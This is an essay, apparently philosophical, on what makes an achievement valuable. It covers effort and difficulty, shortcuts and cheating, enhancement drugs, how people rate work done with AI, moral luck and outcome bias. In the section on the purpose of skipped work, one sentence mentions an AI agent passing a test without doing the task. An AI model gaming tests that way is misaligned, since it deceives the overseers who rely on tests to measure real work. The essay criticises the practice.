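The distinction also weakens Bradford's example, because losing a house and a dog is not part of writing a novel. Readers who agree that Jones achieved more than Smith may be admiring how he coped with his life. Climbing Everest is a clearer example because most of the difficulty comes from the climbing itself.

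### Work that takes no effort

If achievements must be difficult for the achiever, experts seem to achieve less as they improve. Bradford considers the violinist Jascha Heifetz, who could play Paganini's notoriously hard caprices without effort. She says that the performance is not an achievement for Heifetz, but that people can still call it one because it would be difficult for other talented violinists.

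Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, objects that no other violinist gave this performance, so if it is an achievement at all, it must be Heifetz's. He imagines a boy who hates chocolate but has to eat a chocolate bar. Bradford's answer, he argues, is like claiming that there is pleasure in eating it, though not for the boy, because most children like chocolate.

Two examples count against another suggestion, that Heifetz's real achievement was his years of practice. Von Kriegstein notes that plenty of obscure footballers have trained as hard as Lionel Messi but achieve less on the pitch. Hirji describes a violinist who practises for years and injures a wrist just before the concert. This violinist has the same skill as one who goes on to play, but seems to have achieved less.

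In a review of Bradford's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Nomy Arpaly imagines a poet who writes superb short poems in bursts of inspiration and has hardly practised, beyond reading literature for pleasure. The poet exercises reason, in a broad sense, by responding to what makes a line good, but writing the poems takes no willpower. Bradford can reply that most writers would need enormous effort to produce them. Arpaly doubts that this helps, because Bradford explained the value of achievement by the will a person actually exercises, and the effort others would need is not an exercise of the poet's will.

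Bradford might try to find hidden effort in the poet's work. Von Kriegstein's *Effort and Achievement* (2016) cites research on flow, a state of complete absorption. The psychologists Susan Jackson and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi write that athletes in this state expend a great deal of effort, although their performance can seem spontaneous. A poet might do the same. But Dunkle interprets Bradford as treating effort as something a person feels, and on that reading unfelt effort would not count.

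Bradford could also accept that writing the poems would not be much of an achievement, even though they would be wonderful and the poet lucky to have such a gift. People often distinguish between envying a gift and giving credit for using it, so this view is less strange than it sounds. It is still awkward to apply it to the best poems of a generation.

### Hirji's wider range of capacities

Hirji keeps Bradford's perfectionism but drops the requirement of difficulty. On her account, an achievement is a process that competently causes a product and tests the limit of one of the agent's valuable capacities. Besides the will, these plausibly include practical and theoretical reason, creativity and physical ability. Effort alone is enough to show the will, but a poet must write good poems to show creativity, and a violinist may show great musical ability by playing a hard piece with ease. Hirji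 compares this last case with Aristotle's view that a person who does the right thing gladly is better than one who has to struggle against temptation.

Achievement is then judged relative to a capacity. Judith's achievement is great as an exercise of will but small as poetry. Smith and Jones are equal as novelists, though Jones showed more willpower. Taylor and Katy are still equal, because both reached the limit of their talent. But if Taylor suffers a concussion and struggles to write songs as mediocre as Katy's, Taylor's achievement ranks higher on Bradford's theory because it took more effort. Hirji ranks it lower as songwriting and higher as an exercise of will.

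These verdicts are believable, but they share no scale, so Hirji's account can't be used to tell who achieved more overall. She accepts this, and also that "testing the limit" is vague. Her account is still useful for judging work, because an evaluator usually cares about a particular capacity, such as an auditor's skill with evidence for a client or a poet's skill in writing for an editor.

### Difficulty as low odds of success

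Von Kriegstein thinks Bradford has described only one kind of difficulty, which he calls hardness. Carrying all one's furniture down the stairs is hard because it takes intense effort, but in another sense it is not difficult, since most people who try will manage it. Hitting two home runs in a softball game may take no more effort than playing badly, yet most people would fail. He proposes that a task is difficult in this second sense to the degree that an adult of average abilities is likely to fail at it.

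Olympic diving supports the proposal. Dives are ranked by difficulty, but the ranking does not follow physical effort. It cannot follow concentration either, since many dives of different difficulty all demand full concentration. More effort also does not always help. Musicians, for example, can play worse when they try too hard.

On this proposal, Heifetz's performance is an achievement because almost anyone else would fail at it. The greatest achievements combine both kinds of difficulty, so von Kriegstein ranks Messi's best games above Heifetz's effortless caprices, because Messi also exerts himself enormously. Winning the lottery also counts as difficult, but it is not an achievement, since nobody wins it through competence.

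Money causes more problems, because most people could not buy a very expensive car, but a rich person who buys one has done nothing difficult. Von Kriegstein therefore proposes that talent contributes to the greatness of an achievement, while wealth makes a task less difficult. Hirji replies that William's success came from both talent and favourable circumstances. If his poems count as the greater achievement because most people could not write them, he seems to get credit for advantages that Judith never had. If Judith's poems count as greater because most people would have failed in her circumstances, the theory again implies that injustice improved her achievement. Von Kriegstein calls his proposal only a sketch and says that the line between talent and wealth still needs work.

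### The effort of competitors

Dunkle's account measures difficulty by effort, as Bradford's does, but by the effort that an average competitor would need. He explains it with a treasure-hunter who wanders through a desert with a dowsing rod, a stick that supposedly twitches over buried objects, and stumbles on a treasure by luck. The account requires a comparison of two amounts:

A = the effort an average treasure-hunter puts into finding an average treasure

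L = the effort an average treasure-hunter would need to find this treasure

The find is a valuable achievement if L is sufficiently greater than A, and its value increases with the difference. If A is 100 hours of work and L is 400, the find is a considerable achievement. The hours spent with the dowsing rod are irrelevant, because ordinary treasure-hunters do not use one.

For the same reason, writers cannot improve their achievements by injecting themselves with capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, before they work. The pain could add value on Bradford's theory if they still wrote competently, but on Dunkle's it adds nothing unless most other writers do the same. Dunkle accepts that exception because games work this way. The rules of baseball make hitting the ball harder than it has to be, and a good hit is an achievement because of those rules.

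Dunkle's account also handles effortless artists well. One of his examples is Helga, a painter with a comfortable routine whose easiest project is so original that it starts a new movement. The average painter would have needed great effort to produce the same work, so it counts as a great achievement.

Django Reinhardt, who became one of the greatest jazz guitarists after an injury left him unable to use two fingers on the fretboard, is a harder case for the account. Many people would say the injury makes his achievement greater. Dunkle agrees about his relearning the guitar, which was a different activity from learning it with four fingers. But he thinks Reinhardt's music should be compared directly with other guitarists' music, and that anything else would be condescending.

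Unlike Bradford, Dunkle does not require competence. He argues that luck is part of many great achievements, as when an average batter misjudges a pitch, swings in the wrong place and by chance hits the winning home run. Without that requirement, his account has difficulty with shortcuts. An average auditor would have to check forty deeds to be sure of producing a correct list, which might be more work than most lists take. If the activity is "producing a correct list", the copying auditor, who did produce one, seems to have achieved as much as the careful one. By the same reasoning, the helicopter passenger has achieved as much as the climber if the activity is "reaching the summit".

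Dunkle could answer that copying and checking are different activities, as are flying and climbing, and that the average copyist finds copying easy. That is the sensible answer, but it makes the verdict depend on how an evaluator classifies activities, and Dunkle leaves the question of how to classify them to later work. Bradford's competence requirement excludes the copying auditor without any such classification, which is a good reason to keep the requirement.

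### Do people overrate effort?

All these arguments rely on intuitions about examples. Psychologists have found that people respond to effort in ways that could distort such intuitions.

Justin Kruger and colleagues (2004) gave participants a poem and told half of them that it had taken four hours to write and the other half 18. Big Think reports that those told 18 hours rated the poem more highly and put a higher price on it. A similar experiment with a painting had the same result. The researchers called this the effort heuristic, a rule of thumb by which people treat effort as a sign of quality.

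Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023) repeated both experiments in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*. FORRT's database of replications lists the outcome as mixed in its entry *The effort heuristic*. The painting result was replicated with participants from MTurk, an online marketplace for small jobs, but the poem result was not. A revised version of the poem experiment, with participants from the research platform Prolific, gave mixed results.

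The effect also depends on what people believe about art. In *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) ran two experiments in which they prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. They did this openly in one version and more subtly in another, by changing whether participants judged quality or talent first. Participants took effort as a sign of quality only when they had the link between effort and good art in mind. In *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues used 20 drawings from a test of everyday creativity and found the reverse of the usual pattern, which they call an "effort-derogation effect".

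People can misjudge their own work in the same way. In a study by Jiga-Boy, Toma and Corneille (2014), participants who had put more effort into writing slogans mistakenly thought the effort had made their slogans better. Independent judges found no difference.

Burgmer, Forstmann and Stavrova (2019) ran seven studies with 1,463 participants, who read about two people making a product together, one supplying the idea and the other the labour. Participants thought the labourer deserved more of the ownership and the money, mainly because they thought the labourer had made more effort. This held even when participants had supplied the idea themselves.

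*The Moralization of Effort* (Celniker, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies of paid work, personal fitness and charity fundraising, with 5,502 participants. In six of the studies, participants judged people who exerted more effort to be morally better, and in five of those six they also rewarded the effort with money. The effect appeared even when the extra effort did not directly add output, quality or economic value. *See me, judge me, pay me*, a registered report (a study whose plan reviewers approve before the researchers collect data), set out to replicate the effect and concluded that it is robust for judgments about people at work.

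These findings may undermine Bradford's intuitions about some examples but not others. The effort heuristic might influence intuitions about Smith and Jones. Bradford stipulates that their novels are equally good, but readers who hear how much Jones suffered may find it hard not to imagine his as the deeper book. The heuristic cannot explain the reaction to Everest, because the climber and the passenger see the same view from the summit and nobody thinks the climb improves it.

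The findings about moral character are a greater threat because they could explain both reactions. Perhaps admiration for anyone who tries hard is the only reason people think Jones and the climber achieved more. This admiration is plausibly a useful habit, since hard workers are often good to cooperate with, and people may extend it to cases where the effort is useless. The miser in Pritchard's reply to Goldman makes much the same mistake by coming to love money for itself.

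Bradford can accept all the data but reject the critic's explanation of it. If exercising the will is good in itself, people who admire effort that produces nothing are not making a mistake. The critic's explanation shows that they might admire such effort even if it had no value of its own, which makes their admiration weaker evidence for Bradford's view but does not show that the view is false. Judging that someone has a good character is also different from judging that they achieved something great, so experiments on the first kind of judgment are not necessarily evidence about the second.

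Anyone who distrusts the intuition that Jones achieved more than Smith has a similar reason to distrust the intuitions against Bradford, such as the intuition that Heifetz's easy performance was a great achievement. Cho and Schwarz could change what people inferred from effort by making them think of talent, and stories about Heifetz or an inspired poet also make people think of talent. Von Kriegstein's *Effort and Achievement* mentions a similar finding by the educational psychologist John Nicholls, that people value effortless success when they are competing, but in other settings are more satisfied with success that took effort. Dunkle's examples may persuade partly because they make readers think about competitors.

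## Shortcuts, cheating and delegated work

Even people who admire effort don't want a payroll clerk to give up the calculator. The clerk has to work out what 200 employees earned this month, and the employees want to be paid the right amount on time. Using a calculator saves the clerk a lot of work and leaves nobody worse off, since doing the sums on paper would take much longer and lead to more mistakes.

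The harm a shortcut does depends on what people want from the activity. A calculator does no harm in payroll, where people want only the outcome. It would ruin a lesson in long multiplication, even though it would give the same answers, because the students are there to learn the method. People also want something from the method in games, in other kinds of education, and in many crafts and professions.

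### Games

The philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as trying to reach a goal by permitted means, under rules that forbid more efficient ones. The players accept those rules only because they make the activity possible. Suits also defined playing a game more briefly as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

Marathon runners aim to reach a finish line about 42 kilometres from the start. A taxi would be an efficient way to get there, but the rules forbid it, and runners accept this because otherwise there would be no race. Someone who takes a taxi to the finish line reaches the same place as the runners but has not finished a marathon, because that requires getting there on foot.

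Suits also thought that nobody can win a game by cheating, since people who break the rules are not really playing. MacRae (2023), in *Why the rules do not prohibit cheating in sports*, argues against this idea and attributes its survival among philosophers mainly to Suits's influence. The idea fits computer chess, where the program does not accept an illegal move. It fits sports less well, because their rules include penalties. The laws of football set a penalty for handling the ball, so a player who does so is evidently still playing football. In the 1986 World Cup, Diego Maradona punched the ball into England's net, the referee missed it, and Argentina won 2–1. It would be odd to say that Argentina didn't win, even though many people think it didn't deserve to.

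Maradona's foul replaced a moment of football, while the taxi replaced the whole run. But a runner who cuts one corner has done nearly everything a marathon requires and should still be disqualified. How officials should punish a shortcut is therefore a separate question from how much of the activity it replaces.

### Goods that come only from taking part

MacIntyre (2012, first published in 1981), in *The Nature of the Virtues*, describes a clever seven-year-old who likes sweets but has no interest in chess. An adult offers the child 50 cents' worth of sweets for playing once a week, and another 50 cents' worth for winning. As long as the child wants only the sweets, they have every reason to cheat if they can get away with it. In time the child may come to enjoy what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, and cheating would then harm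 only the child.

MacIntyre calls the sweets an external good, because there are other ways to get sweets. Adults play for external goods such as money and status. The skill and imagination are internal goods. People can get them only by playing chess or a very similar game, and only people with experience of the game can properly recognise them. MacIntyre calls a complex cooperative activity a "practice" if it has internal goods and its own standards of excellence. Architecture, farming and physics are practices, but laying bricks and planting turnips are not.

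According to MacIntyre, willingness to cheat makes a practice "pointless except as a device for achieving external goods". That seems right for a habitual cheat but too strong for an occasional one. A chess player who secretly consults a computer in one game out of a hundred has still played the other 99 and learned from them.

By MacIntyre's standards, comparing forty prices with forty deeds is probably not a practice, since it is more like laying bricks than like architecture. Auditing as a whole may be one, because auditors develop a shared sense of what counts as convincing evidence. The auditor who copied may have missed a chance to develop a little of that sense, but a client who wants a correct list has no particular reason to mind.

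### Exercises

A history teacher sets an essay on the causes of the First World War so that students learn to weigh evidence and build an argument. An essay that someone else wrote does not serve that purpose, even if it is excellent. The University of Edinburgh's *Missing the point?* (2026) applies MacIntyre's ideas to students who use generative AI uncritically. These students may still get their degrees, but they lose the intellectual formation and judgement that studying develops.

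Unlike a marathon, an essay is a means to a skill. If another exercise taught the skill just as well in half the time, students could switch to it and lose nothing, whereas driving the marathon route would not replace running it. A student who already has the skill can also skip the essay without missing much, which is why schools let pupils use calculators once they have learned to multiply.

Essays and exams are also meant to show other people what a student can do. The KPMG partner who used AI to answer questions in a test on AI may have known the material well, but the answers were no longer evidence of that.

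### Do drugs make success hollow?

Philosophers have argued about similar questions for decades in the debate over human enhancement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) explains that enhancement usually means a biomedical intervention that improves people beyond what their health requires. Examples are steroids for athletes and drugs such as Ritalin that help healthy students concentrate.

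Critics say that such drugs make success hollow. Michael Sandel argues that the more a baseball player's home runs depend on drugs, the more our admiration shifts from the player to the pharmacist. Leon Kass contrasts drugs with training, which works through words and actions that the learner can understand. He says a drug acts on a person who "plays no role at all". Maslen, Savulescu and Hunt (2019) examine a related objection, which they call "no pain, no praise", that people deserve less praise if a drug reduces the effort they need. The objection seems strongest against drugs that increase motivation, because people who are keen to work don't have to force themselves.

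Defenders reply that these drugs remove obstacles without replacing skill. A student who takes a stimulant before revising chemistry still has to read the textbook and understand it. The drug reduces tiredness, much as a quiet library reduces noise. Frances Kamm adds that people who choose a drug after careful thought are not passive, since the choice is part of how they improve themselves. Roache (2008), in *Enhancement and Cheating*, points out that students already use coffee, software and private tutors, and asks critics to show why drugs are different.

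Whether a drug removes an obstacle or replaces a skill depends on the activity. Beta blockers are heart drugs that also steady the hands. If a nervous surgeon takes one, the patient benefits and has no reason to care how the surgeon's hands became steady. In archery, staying steady under pressure is a large part of what the contest tests, and the sport bans the same drugs. *Cognitive Enhancement, Cheating, and Accomplishment* (2010) likewise recommends distinguishing between activities instead of making blanket judgments about enhancement.

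Kass's argument is therefore too general. Sandel's is more convincing for sport, where spectators admire the player's strength and skill, than for medicine or research. Even in sport, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an unaided success can have a value that an enhanced one lacks without being better overall. Enhanced athletes might attempt things that nobody can do now.

### Cheating others and cheating oneself

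Much of the anger about drugs in sport and exams is about cheating, which can happen whether or not the success is hollow. Schermer (2008), in *On the argument that enhancement is "cheating"*, takes cheating to mean breaking rules to gain an unfair advantage. Organisers can remedy this fairly easily by changing the rules or enforcing them. For example, when a new type of swimsuit gave an advantage at the Sydney Olympics, the International Olympic Committee provided it to every team. Schermer thinks the more serious question is whether enhancement damages the internal goods of a practice, which distributing it more fairly would not prevent.

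An unfair advantage also doesn't necessarily make the result worse. The mathematician Paul Erdős proved many of his theorems while taking amphetamines, and Roache cites the observation that this does not make them less brilliant or important. If drugs helped scientists find a cure for cancer sooner, few patients would mind that this was unfair to rival scientists who hadn't taken them. Fairness matters more when the prize is valuable only because other people don't have it. Roache quotes the economist Fred Hirsch: "if everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better". If the only point of a high exam mark were to beat other candidates, a drug that everyone took would be a waste of money.

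People can also lose something by taking a shortcut that no rule forbids. *Enhancers are Not "Cheating"* (Munkittrick, 2011) quotes the lawyer Matt Lamkin, who says that a person who reaches an end by improper means may have "cheated herself" out of the rewards of the proper means.

Cheating is a separate problem from failing to learn. A student who takes a banned stimulant, studies hard and learns the whole course has still cheated the other students. A student in an evening class without exams who openly lets an AI system do all the homework learns nothing, but deceives nobody and gains no advantage over anyone.

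Being honest about a shortcut therefore removes the deception but not any other loss. If the auditor who copied the list had written "copied from last year, not checked" at the top, the bank would have known that it still needed somebody to check the buildings.

### Achievement gaps at work

In 2016 Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion at the board game Go, lost a match 4–1 to DeepMind's program AlphaGo. He retired in 2019, saying that he could no longer be at the top even if he became the number one. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) fear that many workers will similarly lose opportunities to achieve things at work because machines have taken over the tasks. They call this loss an achievement gap.

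On one account, an achievement should be assessed by four factors: the value of what the person produces, how much of it is due to the person rather than luck, how demanding the person's commitment was, and whether the person acted voluntarily. Effort is only one kind of commitment. A professional may find a marathon easier than a first-time runner does, but has given up years of free time to train for it.

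Danaher and Nyholm argue that automation tends to reduce the first three factors. Workers who maintain machines are like a musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but don't perform. A warehouse worker who follows a route chosen by an algorithm has no chance to be creative. People who supervise machines keep more of the achievement, but even AlphaGo's designers did not work out its winning moves. Some jobs become more demanding in other ways, as when an Uber driver works longer hours to earn a decent wage, but Danaher and Nyholm argue that extra effort on less valuable tasks does not make up for the loss. They accept that finding an easier way to produce something can itself be an achievement.

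Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes a weak version of the argument, that automation will remove some opportunities for achievement, from a strong version, that it will remove more than it creates. The weak version is hard to deny, but Scripter thinks Danaher and Nyholm have not shown the strong one, because new tools may also make new achievements possible. He finds warehouse work an odd example of a threatened achievement, and thinks the problem with following a machine's orders is the loss of autonomy. Tigard's reply, *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, agrees that automation threatens meaningful work but argues that the idea of a "gap" rests on conceptual ambiguities.

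Scripter reports that the philosopher Brett Karlan expects the losses to fall especially on people who are already disadvantaged, and that two other philosophers, Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther, see a further loss in "striving gaps". If machines do all the useful work, people can no longer sensibly set out to do it themselves, so they lose the chance to try as well as the chance to succeed.

Suits's definition suggests that machines that outperform people are less of a threat to games than to jobs. People still run marathons even though cars are faster, because runners never needed the quickest way to the finish line. A program that plays Go better than any person doesn't remove the obstacles that make the game worth playing, although it does take away people's chance to be the best player, human or machine. But if a machine can design safer bridges than any engineer, an engineer who insists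 on working unaided puts drivers at risk for the sake of a personal achievement.

### How people rate work done with AI

*Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. Participants expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and they were right. An earlier poster on the research, *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), shows that people also rated AI users as lazier than employees who got other kinds of help or none, so the objection was not simply to getting help. In a hiring task with real incentives, participants who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire people who did.

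In another study, reviewers of identical computer code rated the engineer's competence 9 per cent lower when they believed the engineer had used AI (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025, *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*). The penalty was larger for women and older workers. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) gives the size of the effect as d = 0.31, meaning that the average ratings differed by 0.31 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating for an AI user was at about the 38th percentile of the ratings for non-users. The penalty was d = 0.46 among reviewers who had not adopted AI and close to zero (d = 0.02) among those who had.

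Butler and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 447 software engineers at Microsoft, nearly all of whom used AI to write code. Each engineer reviewed the same four pieces of code. The researchers randomly labelled each piece's author as junior or senior and as having used AI or not. The AI label lowered ratings of the author's competence by 0.03 points on a standardised scale (d = 0.07), which could easily be due to chance. The junior label lowered competence ratings by 0.18 points and ratings of the code itself by 0.15.

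Familiarity with AI is the most likely explanation for the different results, since reviewers in the earlier study also responded differently depending on how familiar they were with it. But Butler and colleagues did not check whether each participant had noticed the AI label, and an unnoticed label would have no effect. They also cite thirteen experiments by Schilke and Reimann, in which people trusted others less for disclosing that they had used AI, even for proofreading. The loss of trust was smaller among people who liked technology, but it did not disappear.

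If a reviewer can see everything that matters in the code, it is a mistake to mark the code down because a label says AI helped write it. It may still be reasonable to rate the engineer lower, because good code is weaker evidence of skill if AI wrote part of it. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers scored 20 real profiles of other workers, showing how accurate each had been in a first job and how much they had relied on AI. The scorers earned more if they correctly predicted who would do well in a second job. They still gave lower scores to people who relied on AI, even though their own AI use had been judged earlier. If two workers were equally accurate, the one who used less AI probably did know more. How much that matters depends on whether AI will be available in the next job.

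AI systems that review scientific papers show a similar pattern. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared ratings of papers that were identical except for a statement about the use of AI. It found no evidence of a penalty when the statement said that AI had only assisted, but every AI reviewer gave a lower rating when it said that AI had done all the work. The study calls this a bias because the papers were otherwise the same, but reviewers who cannot rerun the experiments may reasonably treat the statement as a clue to errors they cannot see. Still, the study is right that a penalty gives authors a reason to understate what AI did, and it suggests that journals consider hiding the statement from reviewers.

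Freelancers have the same incentive because their next job depends on clients' ratings. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) cites research showing that novices suffer more than established professionals when people think AI produced their work. Experienced workers can sometimes present their use of AI as a sign of sophistication. A disclosure rule could therefore hurt beginners the most.

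The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) found that people judged the use of AI much more harshly for social tasks than for writing code or organising schedules. Everett said that using AI for a social task suggests that a person cares less about the task and what it represents.

### What was the skipped work for?

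A schedule only has to prevent clashes, so it doesn't matter who or what drew it up. A letter of condolence, however, is meant to show that the writer took time to think about the dead person and the family. The family would probably prefer a clumsy letter from a friend to a more graceful one from an AI system.

We can ask the same question about any shortcut: what was the skipped work for, and does anything else now serve that purpose? An auditor who samples invoices still learns roughly how many contain errors, but the copying auditor did nothing that could have revealed that the company had bought or sold a building. An AI agent that passes a test without doing the task has likewise skipped what the test was meant to measure.

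The answer is not always obvious, because work can have purposes that nobody has written down. Suppose an audit firm buys software that compares prices with deeds faster and more accurately than its junior staff, so its clients get better lists. But the juniors used to learn to spot forged deeds by handling thousands of genuine ones, and ten years later the firm may have nobody who can tell when the software is wrong. It could avoid this by training juniors on old forgeries, if it realises in time that the tedious work was also training them.

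Some work serves no useful purpose. If a manager wants reports handwritten only because typing looks too easy, the company loses nothing when an employee types them.

People may also disagree about the purpose of the work. A nursing college sets essays on drug doses so that its nurses will know the doses, and their future patients rely on that knowledge. A student might still say the essays are just a hurdle on the way to a job, and feel no loss after getting an AI system to write them.

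## Luck, and what one result says about the person who produced it

An auditor can work carefully and still get a report wrong because a deed was forged. Another can copy last year's report and be right because nothing has been sold since. A client who judges them only by these reports will think better of the auditor who did no work. The careful auditor could fairly complain, but the client wants to know how much they can learn from one report about an auditor they might hire again next year.

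### Blame and chance

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams began the modern debate about luck and blame with a pair of articles in the 1970s. *The Problem of Moral Luck* retells Nagel's example of someone who gets drunk at a party and drives home. Suppose two people do this and both swerve onto the pavement. One kills a pedestrian, while the other hits nobody because the pavement happens to be empty. Most people would blame the first driver far more, although both drove equally badly.

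This reaction conflicts with what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls the Control Principle: we can morally assess people for something only to the extent that it depends on factors under their control. It implies that we should judge two people alike if they differ only in ways that neither could control. Moral luck occurs when it is correct to judge someone for something that depended significantly on chance. If the Control Principle is true, moral luck never occurs, but our everyday judgments suggest that it occurs all the time.

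Kant held that we should judge people only on what they control. He wrote that a good will that achieved nothing would still shine "like a jewel". Adam Smith likewise held that all praise and blame must ultimately belong to the intention. On this view, the two drunk drivers are equally blameworthy, and the careful auditor deserves the same credit whether or not a forger was at work.

Nagel replies that luck affects much more than results. Someone who collaborated with the Nazis in the 1930s might have led a harmless life if an employer had sent them to Argentina in 1929. People also don't choose the genes and upbringing that shape their characters. If we disregard everything that depends on luck, Nagel says, the area left for moral judgment shrinks "to an extensionless point". The careful auditor may be careful because of a strict first boss. Anyone who denies the copying auditor credit because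 the report was correct by luck has to explain why the careful auditor gets credit for lucky training.

Michael Zimmerman mostly accepts these implications. He thinks a person who would freely have collaborated, but happened to be in Argentina, is as blameworthy as one who did. Few people will agree with that. His treatment of results is easier to accept, because it separates how blameworthy people are from how much they are responsible for. The driver who kills someone is responsible for a death and the other driver is not, but they are equally blameworthy.

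In Williams's best-known case, a lorry driver who is not at fault runs over a child. The driver will feel what Williams calls agent-regret, which a bystander does not feel, and may want to do something for the family. Susan Wolf thinks this response shows a "nameless virtue", a willingness to take more responsibility for the consequences of one's actions than justice requires.

These ideas apply to the auditor who missed the forged deed. The auditor should tell the bank, correct the report and perhaps not charge for the extra work. But the auditor was no more careless than if the forger had picked another company. Results can therefore change what people are responsible for without changing how well they worked.

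Some philosophers think results also affect how much blame someone deserves. Michael Moore argues that once we accept that people should blame themselves more for causing greater harm, we have no good reason to deny moral luck. Hartman, in *In Defense of Moral Luck*, also argues that luck in results can partly determine how blameworthy someone is. This view is more plausible for the drunk driver, who was already at fault, than for the lorry driver.

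Williams also discussed good luck, using a fictional version of the painter Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to paint in the South Seas without knowing whether he has the talent. Williams thought only success could justify the choice, but not every failure would prove it wrong. Bad paintings would, but an injury on the voyage would leave the question open. The copying auditor's correct report does not justify the copying in this way, because its correctness had nothing to do with the auditor's ability.

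Experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery suggest that many people are less committed to moral luck than they seem. When participants compared two stories that differed only in their outcomes, they tended to blame both characters equally. Those who read only one story blamed the character more if it ended in harm, almost entirely because they thought the character had been more negligent, which they seem to have inferred from the harm. This weakens the argument for moral luck from everyday judgments, though it doesn't settle which view of blame is correct.

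### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, tested whether people judge a decision by its result even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. In one of their cases, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in the other.

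Twenty students rated the thinking behind this and 14 other medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision scored 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. When the man made the decision himself, the scores were 1.00 and 0.75. Across all seven matched pairs, students rated decisions 0.70 points higher after a success. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the outcome should count, and seven said no, though those seven also rated decisions higher after a success.

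Participants reading medical stories might suspect that the physician knew something more, so another experiment used gambles on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80 per cent chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated this choice 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. They even rated the safe choice lower, at 9.3 rather than 15.1, when they learned that the gamble would have paid off.

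The bias also affects trust. In the last experiment, students read about a classmate who drew cards on behalf of both of them, winning $20 each for a red card and nothing for a black one. In one condition, the classmate drew first from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards, then switched to a deck that was half red and half black. Switching made sense after a black card but not after a red one, because a red card was evidence that the unknown deck held more red cards. The classmate who lost had therefore made a better decision than the one who won. Yet 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the winner decide for them, and one became less willing. For the loser, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

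Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 participants, each of whom read only one version. They preregistered the study, fixing their plan before collecting data. The physician's decision scored 1.81 after success and 0.45 after failure (d = 1.10). The patient's decision scored 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). These effects are much larger than in the original study, perhaps because participants couldn't compare the two versions. Baron and Hershey's students had seen both, and many remembered their first answer and repeated it.

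Unlike the students in 1988, most people in the replication thought the outcome should count. Only 44 said it definitely or probably should not, and even they rated the decision higher after success than after failure (1.71 against 0.96). The others may have been applying a mistaken standard rather than failing to follow their own. Every participant was told the outcome, so the study cannot show whether success raised the ratings or failure lowered them.

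### When a result is evidence

Baron and Hershey do not say that judging a decision by its result is always a mistake. Their participants knew the odds and knew that the physician had no further information, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from the man's death. Evaluators rarely know that much. If they know only that a space shuttle has exploded, they can reasonably suspect bad decisions. Results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead evaluators about what they knew.

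How much a result reveals depends on how much more often careful people get it than careless ones. Suppose a careful auditor's report is correct 95 per cent of the time and a careless auditor's 80 per cent. A client hires an auditor who is equally likely to be either, and later learns that the report was correct. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the auditor is careful is now:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 / 0.875 ≈ 54%

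The client has learned almost nothing about whether the auditor was careful, because careless auditors are usually right too. The same calculation works for other evidence. Suppose 90 per cent of careful auditors and 10 per cent of careless ones would produce thorough working papers.

| What the client learns | Chance of this if the auditor is careful | Chance of this if the auditor is careless | Chance that the auditor is careful |
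|---|---|---|---|
| One correct report | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Ten correct reports out of ten | 60% | 11% | 85% |
| One wrong report | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Thorough working papers | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| One wrong report, but thorough working papers | 4.5% | 2% | 69% |

One look at the working papers can make the client as confident as 13 correct reports in a row would. The client also learns far more from a single error than from a single correct report, because careless auditors make errors four times as often as careful ones. Still, if the papers behind a wrong report are thorough, the auditor is more likely to be careful than careless, and the client might reasonably look for a forged deed that would explain the error.

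These figures assume that the ten reports are independent tests. If they all concern a company that never buys or sells a building, an auditor who copies the first correct list will get the other nine right. The figures also assume that the papers are hard to fake. If half of all careless auditors could produce convincing papers, as BF Borgers tried to do by changing the dates on old ones, thorough papers would raise the chance that the auditor was careful to only 64 per cent. The last row also assumes that, among equally careful auditors, those with thorough papers are no more likely to be right.

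*Process Orientation*, an essay by a manager at the company Wave, recommends judging employees by whether each decision was right given what they knew at the time, or, in a colleague's words, to "judge the shot while the ball is in the air". The manager asks staff to write down their decisions and uses results only to learn which ways of deciding work best. This is good advice for a manager who can read and understand the decision log, but a client who never sees the working papers has to judge mostly by results.

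### Holmström's informativeness principle

An employer who cannot see how hard someone works faces a similar problem when setting pay. A fixed wage gives the worker no financial reason to work hard. Pay based on results provides that reason, but it also makes the worker's income depend on luck, and most workers want compensation for that risk. In *Moral hazard and observability*, Holmström (1979) asked when it would help to base pay on additional information, which economists call a signal.

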